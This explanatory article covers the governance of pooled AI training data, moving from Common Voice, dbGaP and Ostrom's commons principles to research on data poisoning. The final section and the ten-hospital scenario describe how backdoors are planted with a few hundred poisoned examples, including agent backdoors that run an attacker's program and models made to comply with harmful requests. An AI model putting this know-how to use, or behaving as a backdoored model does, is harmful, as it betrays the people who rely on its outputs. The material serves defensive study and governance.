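# Governing pooled training data against poisoning, free riding and quality decay

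## What a shared pool of training data is and how it can fail

A data pool is training data that several parties supply to train one or more artificial intelligence models. The data may be stored in one place, or each party may keep its own part and join the training from its own site. Speech recognisers, medical diagnostic tools and the large language models behind chatbots are all trained on such pools. Governing a pool means deciding who may add data to it, who may take data from it, who checks the data, and what happens to a member who breaks the rules.

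### How a model learns from examples

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. Suppose the model takes a lung scan and outputs a probability that the scan shows a tumour. The training program feeds in a scan that a radiologist has already labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", measures how far the output is from the label, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next scan. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

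This procedure doesn't test whether the label is true, so a mislabeled scan changes the weights as readily as a correctly labeled one.

Language models learn in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model predicts the next word, almost at random at first, and training adjusts the weights towards the words people actually write. OpenAI says the finished model keeps no copies of the text, but Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, cite research that has extracted personal information from trained models. Either way, deleting a record from the pool does not change a model already trained on it.

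Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on a very large, general body of data. Anthropic, in its public notice on model training, compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete". In post-training, developers use human ratings and prepared examples to make the model useful and safe. This stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the output the developer wants, often for one field. For example, developers might pretrain a diagnostic model on ordinary photographs and fine-tune it on a few thousand scans. A pretraining set is too large for anyone to read in full. People can inspect the smaller fine-tuning set, but each example makes up a larger share of it.

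### Why one developer's data comes from many hands

Part of the reason is that modern pretraining sets hold trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which developers by default take from the public internet, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). Even that project, which set out to use only public-domain and openly licensed text, drew on 30 sources.

Commercial developers combine data from many sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports over 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), other public datasets, private partners, OpenAI's own web crawler, ChatGPT users, professionals who wrote examples of office work, and earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with licensed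 data, material from GitHub and Hugging Face, and physical texts. A flaw in Common Crawl can therefore reach the models of two competing companies.

Outsiders learn little beyond these broad categories. European Union law requires such summaries, and regulators have been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by a research group in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the group found none. It grades the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

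Specialised models also need many contributors, in their case because each example is expensive. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) uses the example of self-driving cars, where somebody has to drive the car to produce each data point. Some problems cost too much for any single firm to solve with its own data, so firms can solve them only by sharing the cost.

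### Three kinds of pool

Common Voice, a project of the Mozilla Foundation, is an open collection of recorded speech. According to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), it began with English in 2017 and opened to other languages a year later, and anyone can add sentences, recordings or checks. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that two independent upvotes admit a recording to the validated set and two downvotes reject it. Anyone may then use the data, because the project gives up its rights in it. The December 2025 release held 38,932 hours of scripted speech in 289 languages, of which volunteers had validated 25,886 hours, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025).

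A controlled-access repository releases data only to approved users who sign terms of use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs one called the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic data together with facts about the people it came from. Under its data sharing policy, NIH expects investigators who generate large-scale human genomic data to deposit them in such a repository. Getting data out is harder, because the applicant's own institution must first co-sign the request (NIH, *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*) and an NIH Data Access Committee must then review and approve it (Federal Register, 2026). NIH also prohibits users from sharing generative models that they have trained on its controlled-access genomic data (*Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, 2025).

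In a federated training network, the raw data stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on its own records and sends back the changed weights. The server averages these into a new model and starts the next round. This is useful to hospitals because privacy law often stops them from sharing patient records. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 20 institutions in several countries trained EXAM this way, a model that uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient will need.

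Three roles recur in all of these, though the same party may hold more than one.

| Pool | Contributors | Steward | Data users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Volunteers who write, read or check sentences | Mozilla | Anyone who downloads a release |
| dbGaP | Researchers who deposit genomic studies | NIH | Researchers with an approved request |
| EXAM | The 20 institutions, through model updates | The team running the central server | Chiefly the same institutions |

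A contributor supplies data, or updates computed from data. The steward runs the pool and applies its rules. A data user takes data out or trains a model on the pool. These roles fit web archives poorly, because most of the people who wrote the pages never chose to contribute. They have only a limited way to refuse. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state that their crawlers respect it.

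A steward can run an open or a gated pool whether or not the data is sensitive. Tarkowski and Warso class Common Voice as open sharing of personal data, since a voice belongs to a person, and UK Biobank, a large British store of health data, as gated sharing of personal data. Among pools of non-personal data, they class Wikipedia as open and the HathiTrust library collection as gated.

### How a pool gets worse although copying does not use it up

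Economists call data non-rivalrous because any number of people can use the same records without using them up, whereas a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore observe that, leaving privacy aside, society gains most in the short run from giving everyone free access to data that already exist.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, follows earlier work by Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom in arguing that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that curating, documenting and hosting it, and maintaining its provenance (the record of where the data came from, who handled it and what changed), takes scarce labour. A volunteer who spends an hour checking one recording cannot spend that hour on another. In that respect a data pool resembles a common-pool resource, a shared resource that is hard to keep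 others from using and that one party's use or neglect makes worse for the rest. Ostrom's design principles address resources of this kind.

Common Voice's Pashto collection illustrates the shortage. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) follows it through three releases. In June 2023 it held 1.49 hours of speech, 85% of which volunteers had validated. By December 2024 it held 115 hours with 56% validated, and a year later 2,769 hours with 35% validated. The validated part grew about fifteenfold in that last year, but recording grew faster, and some 1.57 million clips, about two thirds of the total, were still waiting for enough votes. Jahani and colleagues stress that unchecked clips are not necessarily bad, but they can't yet be used for training that needs verified transcripts. Backlogs are common elsewhere on the platform too. According to Mozilla Common Voice's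 *Release live*, about 25% of scripted recordings and 40% of spontaneous ones in the later version 26.0 still need validation.

The supply of willing people is also limited. Jahani and colleagues measured how unevenly the 6,654 Pashto speakers contributed and found a Gini coefficient of 0.941. The coefficient is 0 when everyone gives the same amount and approaches 1 when a single person gives everything. A pool that depends so heavily on a few people is at risk if those few lose interest or if one of them is careless.

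People's interest in contributing also depends partly on what they believe about each other. Karimireddy and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to contribute when they thought others were taking without giving, even where nobody was. Tarkowski and Warso worry that if only the richest companies profit from shared resources, the trust that sustains those resources may wear away. Both effects would reduce future contributions without changing the records already in the pool.

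### Harm, self-interest and neglect

Poisoning means deliberately supplying data to make a model misbehave. The misbehaviour may be general, such as fewer correct diagnoses, or it may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model performs normally on every test that lacks the trigger. Planting one can also take little data. In a 2025 experiment on language models, Anthropic and its partners did it with 250 documents.

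Free riding is taking the benefit of the pool while contributing little or nothing of value. Free riders still want the pool to succeed, because they benefit from it. If the rules reward contributions, the same self-interest can lead contributors to fabricate data by passing off invented or machine-generated records as real. Unlike a poisoner, a fabricator does not care what the model learns, even when the damage looks alike.

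Quality can decay without anyone intending harm. Labels contain mistakes, records go out of date, equipment ages, and machine-made text and images end up in collections that were supposed to be human-made.

A steward who looks only at the data often cannot tell which of these has happened. In the forum thread *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, a Common Voice volunteer called Libra reported that 40 to 50% of the 100 to 200 Russian clips they had checked were synthetic voices. This was one person's informal check, so the figure is weak evidence about the Russian collection as a whole. Nobody in the thread mentioned payment or an attack, and Libra quoted another participant who thought synthetic voices were welcome as a way of adding variety. The project replied that they were not welcome and asked volunteers to vote such clips down. A clearer instruction on the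 recording page would help if the cause was a misunderstanding, but it would not stop a saboteur.

### Ten hospitals

The following hypothetical case illustrates how the failures interact. Ten hospitals agree to pool labelled lung scans and train a diagnostic model that all of them will use. A small joint office acts as steward, and each hospital is both a contributor and a data user.

One of the ten contributors is hostile, perhaps because its management wants the project to fail or because an intruder controls its network. The effect on the pool is the same either way. It submits ordinary-looking scans with a faint mark in one corner and labels them all "no tumour", whatever they show, so that the model learns to report no tumour in any scan with the mark.

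Several other hospitals would rather wait, because preparing scans takes up radiologists' time and a hospital that sends nothing will still receive the model. Waiting makes sense for each hospital individually, but if all ten waited, there would be no model.

One honest hospital has an outdated scanner, so its images are grainy even though its radiologists label them carefully. If its patients are also sicker than those at the other hospitals, the model may learn to use graininess as a sign of disease.

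The steward would naturally address withholding first, since an empty pool is the most visible problem, and the simplest remedy is to pay for each scan. If the steward pays p per scan, a real scan costs c to take and label, and a fake costs f to generate, then a hospital earns p − c on a real scan and p − f on a fake. Because f is smaller than c, the fake earns more at every level of p, and raising p makes both more attractive. Payment by volume can therefore end the withholding but fill the pool with fabricated data, unless someone checks the submitted scans. It also rewards the hostile hospital for sending more and gives the hospital with the old scanner no reason to replace it.

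Suppose the steward then installs a filter that discards scans unlike the majority. It removes the grainy scans first, but may well pass the hostile hospital's scans, which look normal apart from a faint mark. If they do pass, the model will have a backdoor and no examples from old equipment. It will then probably do worse on patients at the hospital with the old equipment, which was the only one that had done nothing wrong.

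Strict admission has a different drawback. Background checks and security audits might keep the hostile hospital out, unless the intruder arrives after the audit, but they make joining more expensive for everyone else. They also give hospitals that were already inclined to wait a defensible reason to keep waiting.

Compulsory sharing could backfire, as Karimireddy and colleagues describe in their self-driving example. If a government orders the companies to open their driving data to one another, each may collect less and rely on what the others collect. The hospitals could likewise label fewer scans without breaking any rule, as long as each handed over every labelled scan it had.

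## Ostrom's rules for shared resources and how far they fit data

Each of the ten hospitals does what makes sense for itself, and the pool they all depend on gets worse. Ecologists and political scientists studied this pattern in pastures, fisheries and canals decades before anyone pooled training data, and many proposals for governing a data pool borrow from their work.

### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share the damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

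More generally, if an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does total damage D, which n herdsmen share equally, the owner gains as long as D/n is less than 1. With ten herdsmen, he gains by adding an animal even if the total damage is nine times what he earns from it.

Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people harm a shared resource by adding something to it. A factory owner discharges untreated waste because his share of the damage is smaller than the cost of treating the waste. A data pool is closer to this case. A hospital that skips the second review of its labels saves a radiologist's time and bears perhaps a tenth of the resulting harm to the model.

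Hardin's remedy for land was private property or something like it. Nobody can fence off pollution, so he wanted laws or taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. He called the general approach "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected.

### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Hardin had described open access, a pasture with no members and no rules, but many real commons have both members and rules. Some irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures have lasted for centuries under rules that their users wrote. In a later essay on the website of the Garrett Hardin Society, Hardin wrote that, judging from his critics, his weightiest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

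Looking back on her work in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom writes that some users of a shared resource, though not all, spend time devising rules and follow them as long as they believe most others do. They also watch one another and use their own resources to punish offenders. Standard economic theory predicts none of this, because rules and enforcement benefit every user, including those who did not help, and so are themselves open to free riding. Yet in experiments where subjects interacted only once and the theory predicts no contributions, they gave on average 40 to 60% of the amount that would have been best for the group.

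Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager also divided ownership into separate rights to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others and sell any of these rights. Many long-lasting systems did not include the right to sell. Schlager found that inshore fishers with the rights to enter, harvest and manage were able to organise themselves, and that the right to exclude outsiders made them better able to do so.

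Data pools divide these rights in unusual ways. An approved dbGaP user may enter and harvest, but NIH decides who else gets in. Common Voice cannot exclude users, but its validators can reject recordings, so its boundary applies only to contributions.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful commons shared, but after weeks of rereading cases she had found none. She then looked for more general patterns by comparing the long-lived systems with the failures, and found eight. She did not think the fishers and farmers in these systems had the patterns consciously in mind.

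*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) adapts each principle to shared data. The right-hand column gives the kind of rules this adaptation implies.

| Principle | In a long-lived fishery, forest or irrigation system | In a data pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Users know where the resource ends and which households may harvest it | The steward publishes the pool's purpose, who may contribute, who may use the data and what data belong in it |
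| Benefits in proportion to costs, under rules that suit local conditions | Those who take more water supply more labour or money, and limits suit the place | Members who gain more supply more data, checking or money, and quality standards suit the type of data |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Contributors and data users vote on the rules or elect the people who set them |
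| Monitoring | Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and its users | Auditors who answer to the members check incoming data and watch how data users behave |
| Graduated sanctions | A first or minor offence brings a mild penalty, and worse offences bring heavier ones | A careless batch brings a warning, and repeated or deliberate breaches lead to suspension or expulsion |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes locally, quickly and cheaply | A panel hears complaints about rejected data before anyone goes to court |
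| Recognition of the right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules | The pool has a legal form, and data protection law permits its rules |
| Nested levels | Small groups handle local matters and larger bodies handle what lies between them | Each hospital or language community checks its own data, and a joint body sets common standards |

The mild first penalty puzzled Ostrom, who had studied the police for 15 years and knew the theory that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence. In many of her cases the first fine was far too small for that. She came to see the fine as a way of informing people. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and the others learn that somebody is watching, so they can keep obeying without feeling like suckers. A small fine also lets a user who broke the rule by mistake or in hardship stay in the group.

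### What later tests found

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 studies on their support for Ostrom's principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, which means much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

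They also coded 77 individual cases, after splitting three of the principles in two, and checked whether each resulting principle was present where management had succeeded and absent where it had failed. Monitors who answer to the users fitted this pattern at the highest rate, in 35 of the 38 cases with enough information. Proportion between what users put in and what they take out fitted in 20 of 22 cases, and graduated sanctions in 25 of 36. Nested levels had the lowest rate, 34 of 51, and their association with success fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Thirteen of the 20 failed systems in that comparison also had nested levels.

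These are correlations, and in some of them the causation may be reversed. Cox and colleagues cite an Indian study in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble.

*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success that also required an absence of conflict and distrust among users. Successful systems had on average 8.7 of the 11 parts and failed ones 4.3. In this analysis, the presence of any single principle explained very little, and success depended on combinations that varied with the resource. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones. Proportionality and rules suited to local conditions mattered everywhere.

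Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and the coders sometimes disagreed with Cox and colleagues about the same case. Still, a steward should probably be wary of adopting only one or two principles and expecting part of the benefit. It is unclear how much of this applies to data, since nearly all the evidence comes from forests, fisheries, irrigation and pasture.

### From fisheries to knowledge

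In 2007 Hess and Ostrom used their argument about scarce upkeep to extend the theory to knowledge. Michael Madison, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg then turned the idea into a method for case studies. According to Garrido-Merchán, they observed that people construct the boundaries of a knowledge commons, whereas a lake already has a shore, and that the sharing arrangement often produces the resource it governs. Researchers using their method therefore examine how a community drew its boundaries, who contributes, how open it is and what resulted.

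That second observation changes the purpose of the rules. Fish exist before anyone regulates fishing, but the Pashto speech collection did not exist until volunteers recorded it, so limits on harvesting would not have helped create it.

Garrido-Merchán also draws on Yochai Benkler's account of how volunteers produce things like free software. In his account, volunteer production works when the job splits into small, independent pieces and combining them takes little effort. Common Voice asks volunteers for very small pieces, such as one sentence read aloud. Combining them takes the most effort, as the backlog of unchecked clips shows.

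### Is a data pool the right kind of resource?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. Some people mean that data is a common-pool resource, which is an economic classification. Others mean that people ought to hold data in common, which is a political claim and could be right whatever data's economic characteristics. She objects that writers who make the political claim then use Ostrom's principles, which belong to the economic one.

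If data meets the economic definition of a common-pool resource, stewards can draw on a tested body of advice. However, data is non-rivalrous, as Purtova herself points out, and a gated repository also fails the requirement that users be hard to keep out.

Hess and Ostrom's point about upkeep meets part of this objection. Use also spoils at least one kind of data. Garrido-Merchán notes that a benchmark, a set of questions for testing models, becomes contaminated when developers train on its test items. If the hospitals set aside 500 scans to test their model and one hospital trains on them, none of the hospitals can rely on the test. For ordinary training data, though, the danger lies in what people contribute or fail to contribute. Purtova allows that the principles may transfer to a limited extent because they also deal with problems of cooperation, and this seems right. Proportional burdens,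 monitoring and cheap dispute settlement carry over fairly well, but limits on how much each member takes mostly do not. Boundaries need to be tightest where data enters the pool.

Size and anonymity are harder problems to solve. Laboratory subjects who decide anonymously and cannot talk overharvest, much as Hardin would expect. Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that simply letting people communicate reduces overharvesting. Hospital directors can meet, but the people whose pages end up in Common Crawl number in the millions and mostly don't know that they are contributors. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong describes a similar problem on land. Almost 80% of the farmers surveyed in one community in the buffer zone of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve knew nothing about the reserve or where it ended, even though many maps show well-defined boundaries.

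Monitoring in the classic cases also relies on harm that people can see. Cox and colleagues describe a Peruvian irrigation system whose farmers water one section of land at a time. This saves water and, because everyone is in the same fields, makes cheating easy to spot with almost no extra effort. A mislabelled scan does its damage inside a model, perhaps months later. By the time somebody notices, the contributor may have left or may be one of several who could have caused it, so the group may not know whom to give a mild warning.

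Ostrom's rules fit hostile members worst. She had in mind "fallible, norm-adopting individuals", who cooperate if others do and slip when tempted. A poacher still fits this description, since he wants the fish and would be sorry to see them gone, but a poisoner wants to do damage, so reciprocity gives him no reason to stop. He can also use what he learns from a first penalty to improve his method. A steward can keep graduated sanctions without giving an attacker several attempts by separating containment from punishment. The steward quarantines a suspicious batch at once, whoever sent it, and decides later whether to warn or expel the sender. Hospitals that were only careless then lose a little time but keep their standing.

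### Who makes the rules, and in what legal form

A fishery's rules mostly affect the people who fish there. A hospital pool also affects patients, who supply no scans in their own name and never see the model. Ruhaak and colleagues say that anyone affected should have some way to influence decisions, which would include patients. The CARE principles, drawn up for data about Indigenous peoples, go further and give authority to the community as a whole, so it may restrict a collection that its individual members were willing to share.

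Members can have a formal say in the rules but little influence over them. Ostrom warned that where a local elite makes most of the decisions, the rules can be expected to favour it. In a data pool, the elite is likely to be whoever supplies the most data, such as a hospital with half the scans. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), also by Garrido-Merchán, proposes separating voting power from the size of a member's contribution, but he concedes that a dominant supplier keeps its leverage if it can threaten to leave.

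Nested levels of governance are the usual way to manage a large shared resource. In large irrigation systems, one set of rules divides water among the main branches and another divides it among the farmers along a single channel. Common Voice could develop a similar structure, because clips in each language, such as Pashto or Quechua, need to be judged by people who speak it. Since the evidence for this principle in natural resources is weak, it makes sense to treat nesting as a practical convenience and judge each case by whether the lower level actually does the checking.

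A pool also needs a legal form if it is to sign contracts and hold rights. Garrido-Merchán describes two that lawyers and computer scientists have proposed for data:

- In a data trust, people pool their rights of control over their data and hand them to a trustee, whom the law binds to act in their interest. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who developed the idea in 2019, wanted many trusts with different terms, so that people could choose one and move to another. How much say members have depends on whether they can instruct the trustee or can only leave.
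- A data cooperative belongs to its members, who govern it democratically and share what it earns. Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland modelled theirs on the credit union. Garrido-Merchán thinks a large cooperative would struggle to audit its own members and to pay for the computing power that training requires.

Leaving is a weaker protection here than it sounds, since models already trained on a member's records stay as they are.

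### Frameworks for data pools

Ruhaak and colleagues wrote their translation, a joint effort of Mozilla and Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop, as questions for people setting up a pool. Some cover things a steward busy with data might forget, such as how to value contributors' time, how people should behave on the forum, and whether a member who broke a rule can earn back trust. The translation doesn't give right answers, so two pools could answer every question thoughtfully and adopt opposite rules.

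Tarkowski and Warso, writing for the organisation Open Future, offer six principles of their own. They advise stewards to share as much as possible within necessary limits, document the data, respect the choices of the people who made it or whom it describes, protect the commons, maintain quality, and set up trusted institutions with community involvement. None of the six principles is specifically about penalties or disputes. On protecting the commons, they note that "share alike" licences oblige anyone who builds on a shared work to share the result, but they doubt that the obligation survives once the work has become training data. They point to Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges large commercial users for a dedicated feed of Wikipedia's content, as another way of getting something back.

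Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy has the widest scope. He crosses Ostrom's eight principles with five resources people might share (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy) and places ten types of institution on the grid. He rates federated health consortia as strong on boundaries and monitoring, because everyone can see who takes part, and weak on graduated sanctions, because their only sanction against a member that sends corrupted updates is expulsion. The monitoring rating looks generous, because a consortium can see that a hospital sent an update but can't see the records behind it.

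Garrido-Merchán calls his ratings "a map, not a measurement", and the same caution applies to the other two frameworks. All three help a steward notice a missing rule, but none compares pools that adopted the principles with pools that did not. His claim that institutions last longer when they pool several of the five resources therefore rests on his reading of examples. Cox and colleagues had firmer evidence because they could count which fisheries and forests had failed.

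## How few bad contributions it takes to poison a model

The hostile hospital was one of ten contributors, so it might have supplied a tenth of the scans, but it could probably have planted its backdoor with far fewer. In several experiments since 2025, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed hardly changed as researchers added honest data, and a few hundred were enough to make a model misbehave in simple ways.

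### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose first that the hostile hospital only wants to make the model worse, without planting a backdoor, so it swaps the labels on ordinary scans. For each false label, the other nine hospitals supply about nine correct ones on similar images. These move the same weights in the opposite direction and largely cancel the effect of the false labels. The model still loses some accuracy, which the steward can measure on any set of correctly labelled scans.

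A backdoor escapes this vote because no other hospital's scans carry the mark. The simplest kind of diagnostic model shows why. It multiplies each feature of the scan by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that there is a tumour. For this model, the derivative that training uses to adjust a weight is

∂L/∂w = (p − y)·x

where x is the strength of the feature, and y is 1 if the label is "tumour" and 0 if it is "no tumour". Take a scan that shows an obvious tumour, carries the mark and has the label "no tumour". Here p is close to 1, y is 0 and x, for the mark, is 1. Training therefore lowers the mark's weight by almost the full learning rate η. On an honest scan there is no mark, so x is 0 and the derivative is 0 as well. However many honest scans the pool holds, none of them pushes the weight back up. The marked scans also weaken the features of real tumours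 a little, but there the honest scans do push back.

After training on enough marked scans, the model gives the mark more weight than any sign of a tumour. Large networks are more complicated than this, since they use the same weights for many features, and further training can disturb a backdoor by accident. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to expect the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their share of the pool.

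A trigger can be an ordinary topic, such as a famous person, rather than a visible mark or an odd phrase. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models to test defences. Some wrote negatively about one famous person and normally about everything else. In another model, the trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor in up to 97% of tests. An attacker may therefore not know exactly what will trigger a backdoor.

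### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe because developers train them on more text, so an attacker has to supply more poison. At 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250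 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The study measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher the more random a text looks. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. In the charts Anthropic published with its account of the study, the smallest model ends at a rise of about 240 with 250 documents and the others at roughly 400 to 500, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison. At 500 documents the difference mostly disappeared.

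The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it still learned the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues then taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the switch. This would fit the arithmetic for the marked scans, where each update moves the weight one step further.

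Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. In one experiment, the backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In another, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

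For the Llama model they fitted a formula to the success rate A:

A = 0.86 · n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example shrinks k by 14%, so the size of the set soon makes little difference. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% success in a set of 1,000, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would also fit the data, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

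### Later training and more harmful behaviour

Few attackers would work hard to make a chatbot produce gibberish, but Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their pretrained models also hadn't gone through the post-training that commercial models get.

Further training weakened their backdoors. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. When fine-tuning began with all the poisoned examples, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed directly at the misbehaviour worked faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, these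 examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, so a steward can't write them without knowing what the backdoor does.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) created a harmful backdoor that survived post-training on clean data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models to act as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a folder with a certain company's name in its path.

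After all the later training, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. On a single attempt, the largest model did it about half the time. Without the trigger it behaved normally, and the poisoned models scored within a point of a clean model on general tests after pretraining.

This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. In that dataset, 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. In single runs with 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate at the end of training was between 0 and 1.4%, and with 250 it was zero at every size. The 250 figure therefore applies to simple behaviour, and a steward shouldn't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are safe or that 250 are enough for any attack.

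It is also less clear that the number of poisoned documents alone determines how often an attack produces harmful behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a different trigger, Hu and colleagues got 20.8% success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion. If only the number of documents mattered, the two rates should have been about the same. But these were single runs, and three runs of the larger model with that trigger at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so chance could explain much of the gap.

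The evidence from fine-tuning is firmer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 runs with another harmful agent backdoor. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and that no attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an exception. It describes models fine-tuned to express more love of Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, and concludes that this kind of attack depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. That comparison alone can't show whether the percentage or the number matters, because both 2,000 and 4,000 may be more than the attack needs. A better test would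 keep the 2,000 poisoned examples and add clean data.

Whether larger models are easier to poison is also uncertain. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly. Hughes and colleagues found no steady trend between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their backdoor, which made models label dangerous requests as safe, worked in 100% of tests on the smallest model, 15% on one with 8 billion parameters and 96% on the largest. Their six models came from four families, so they differed in more than size. These results give a steward little reason to expect a bigger model to be safer.

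### False medical facts without a trigger

An attacker can also do harm by teaching a model false facts, which need no trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this information made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

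The unchanged scores are the more worrying result for a steward. Swapped labels on ordinary scans would lower the model's accuracy on an ordinary test, but a few false claims about treatments may not affect scores on a test of general language ability, which covers other topics. Alber and colleagues reported the amount of false text as a share of one dataset, so it is hard to say how many false articles an attacker would need in a larger or smaller pool.

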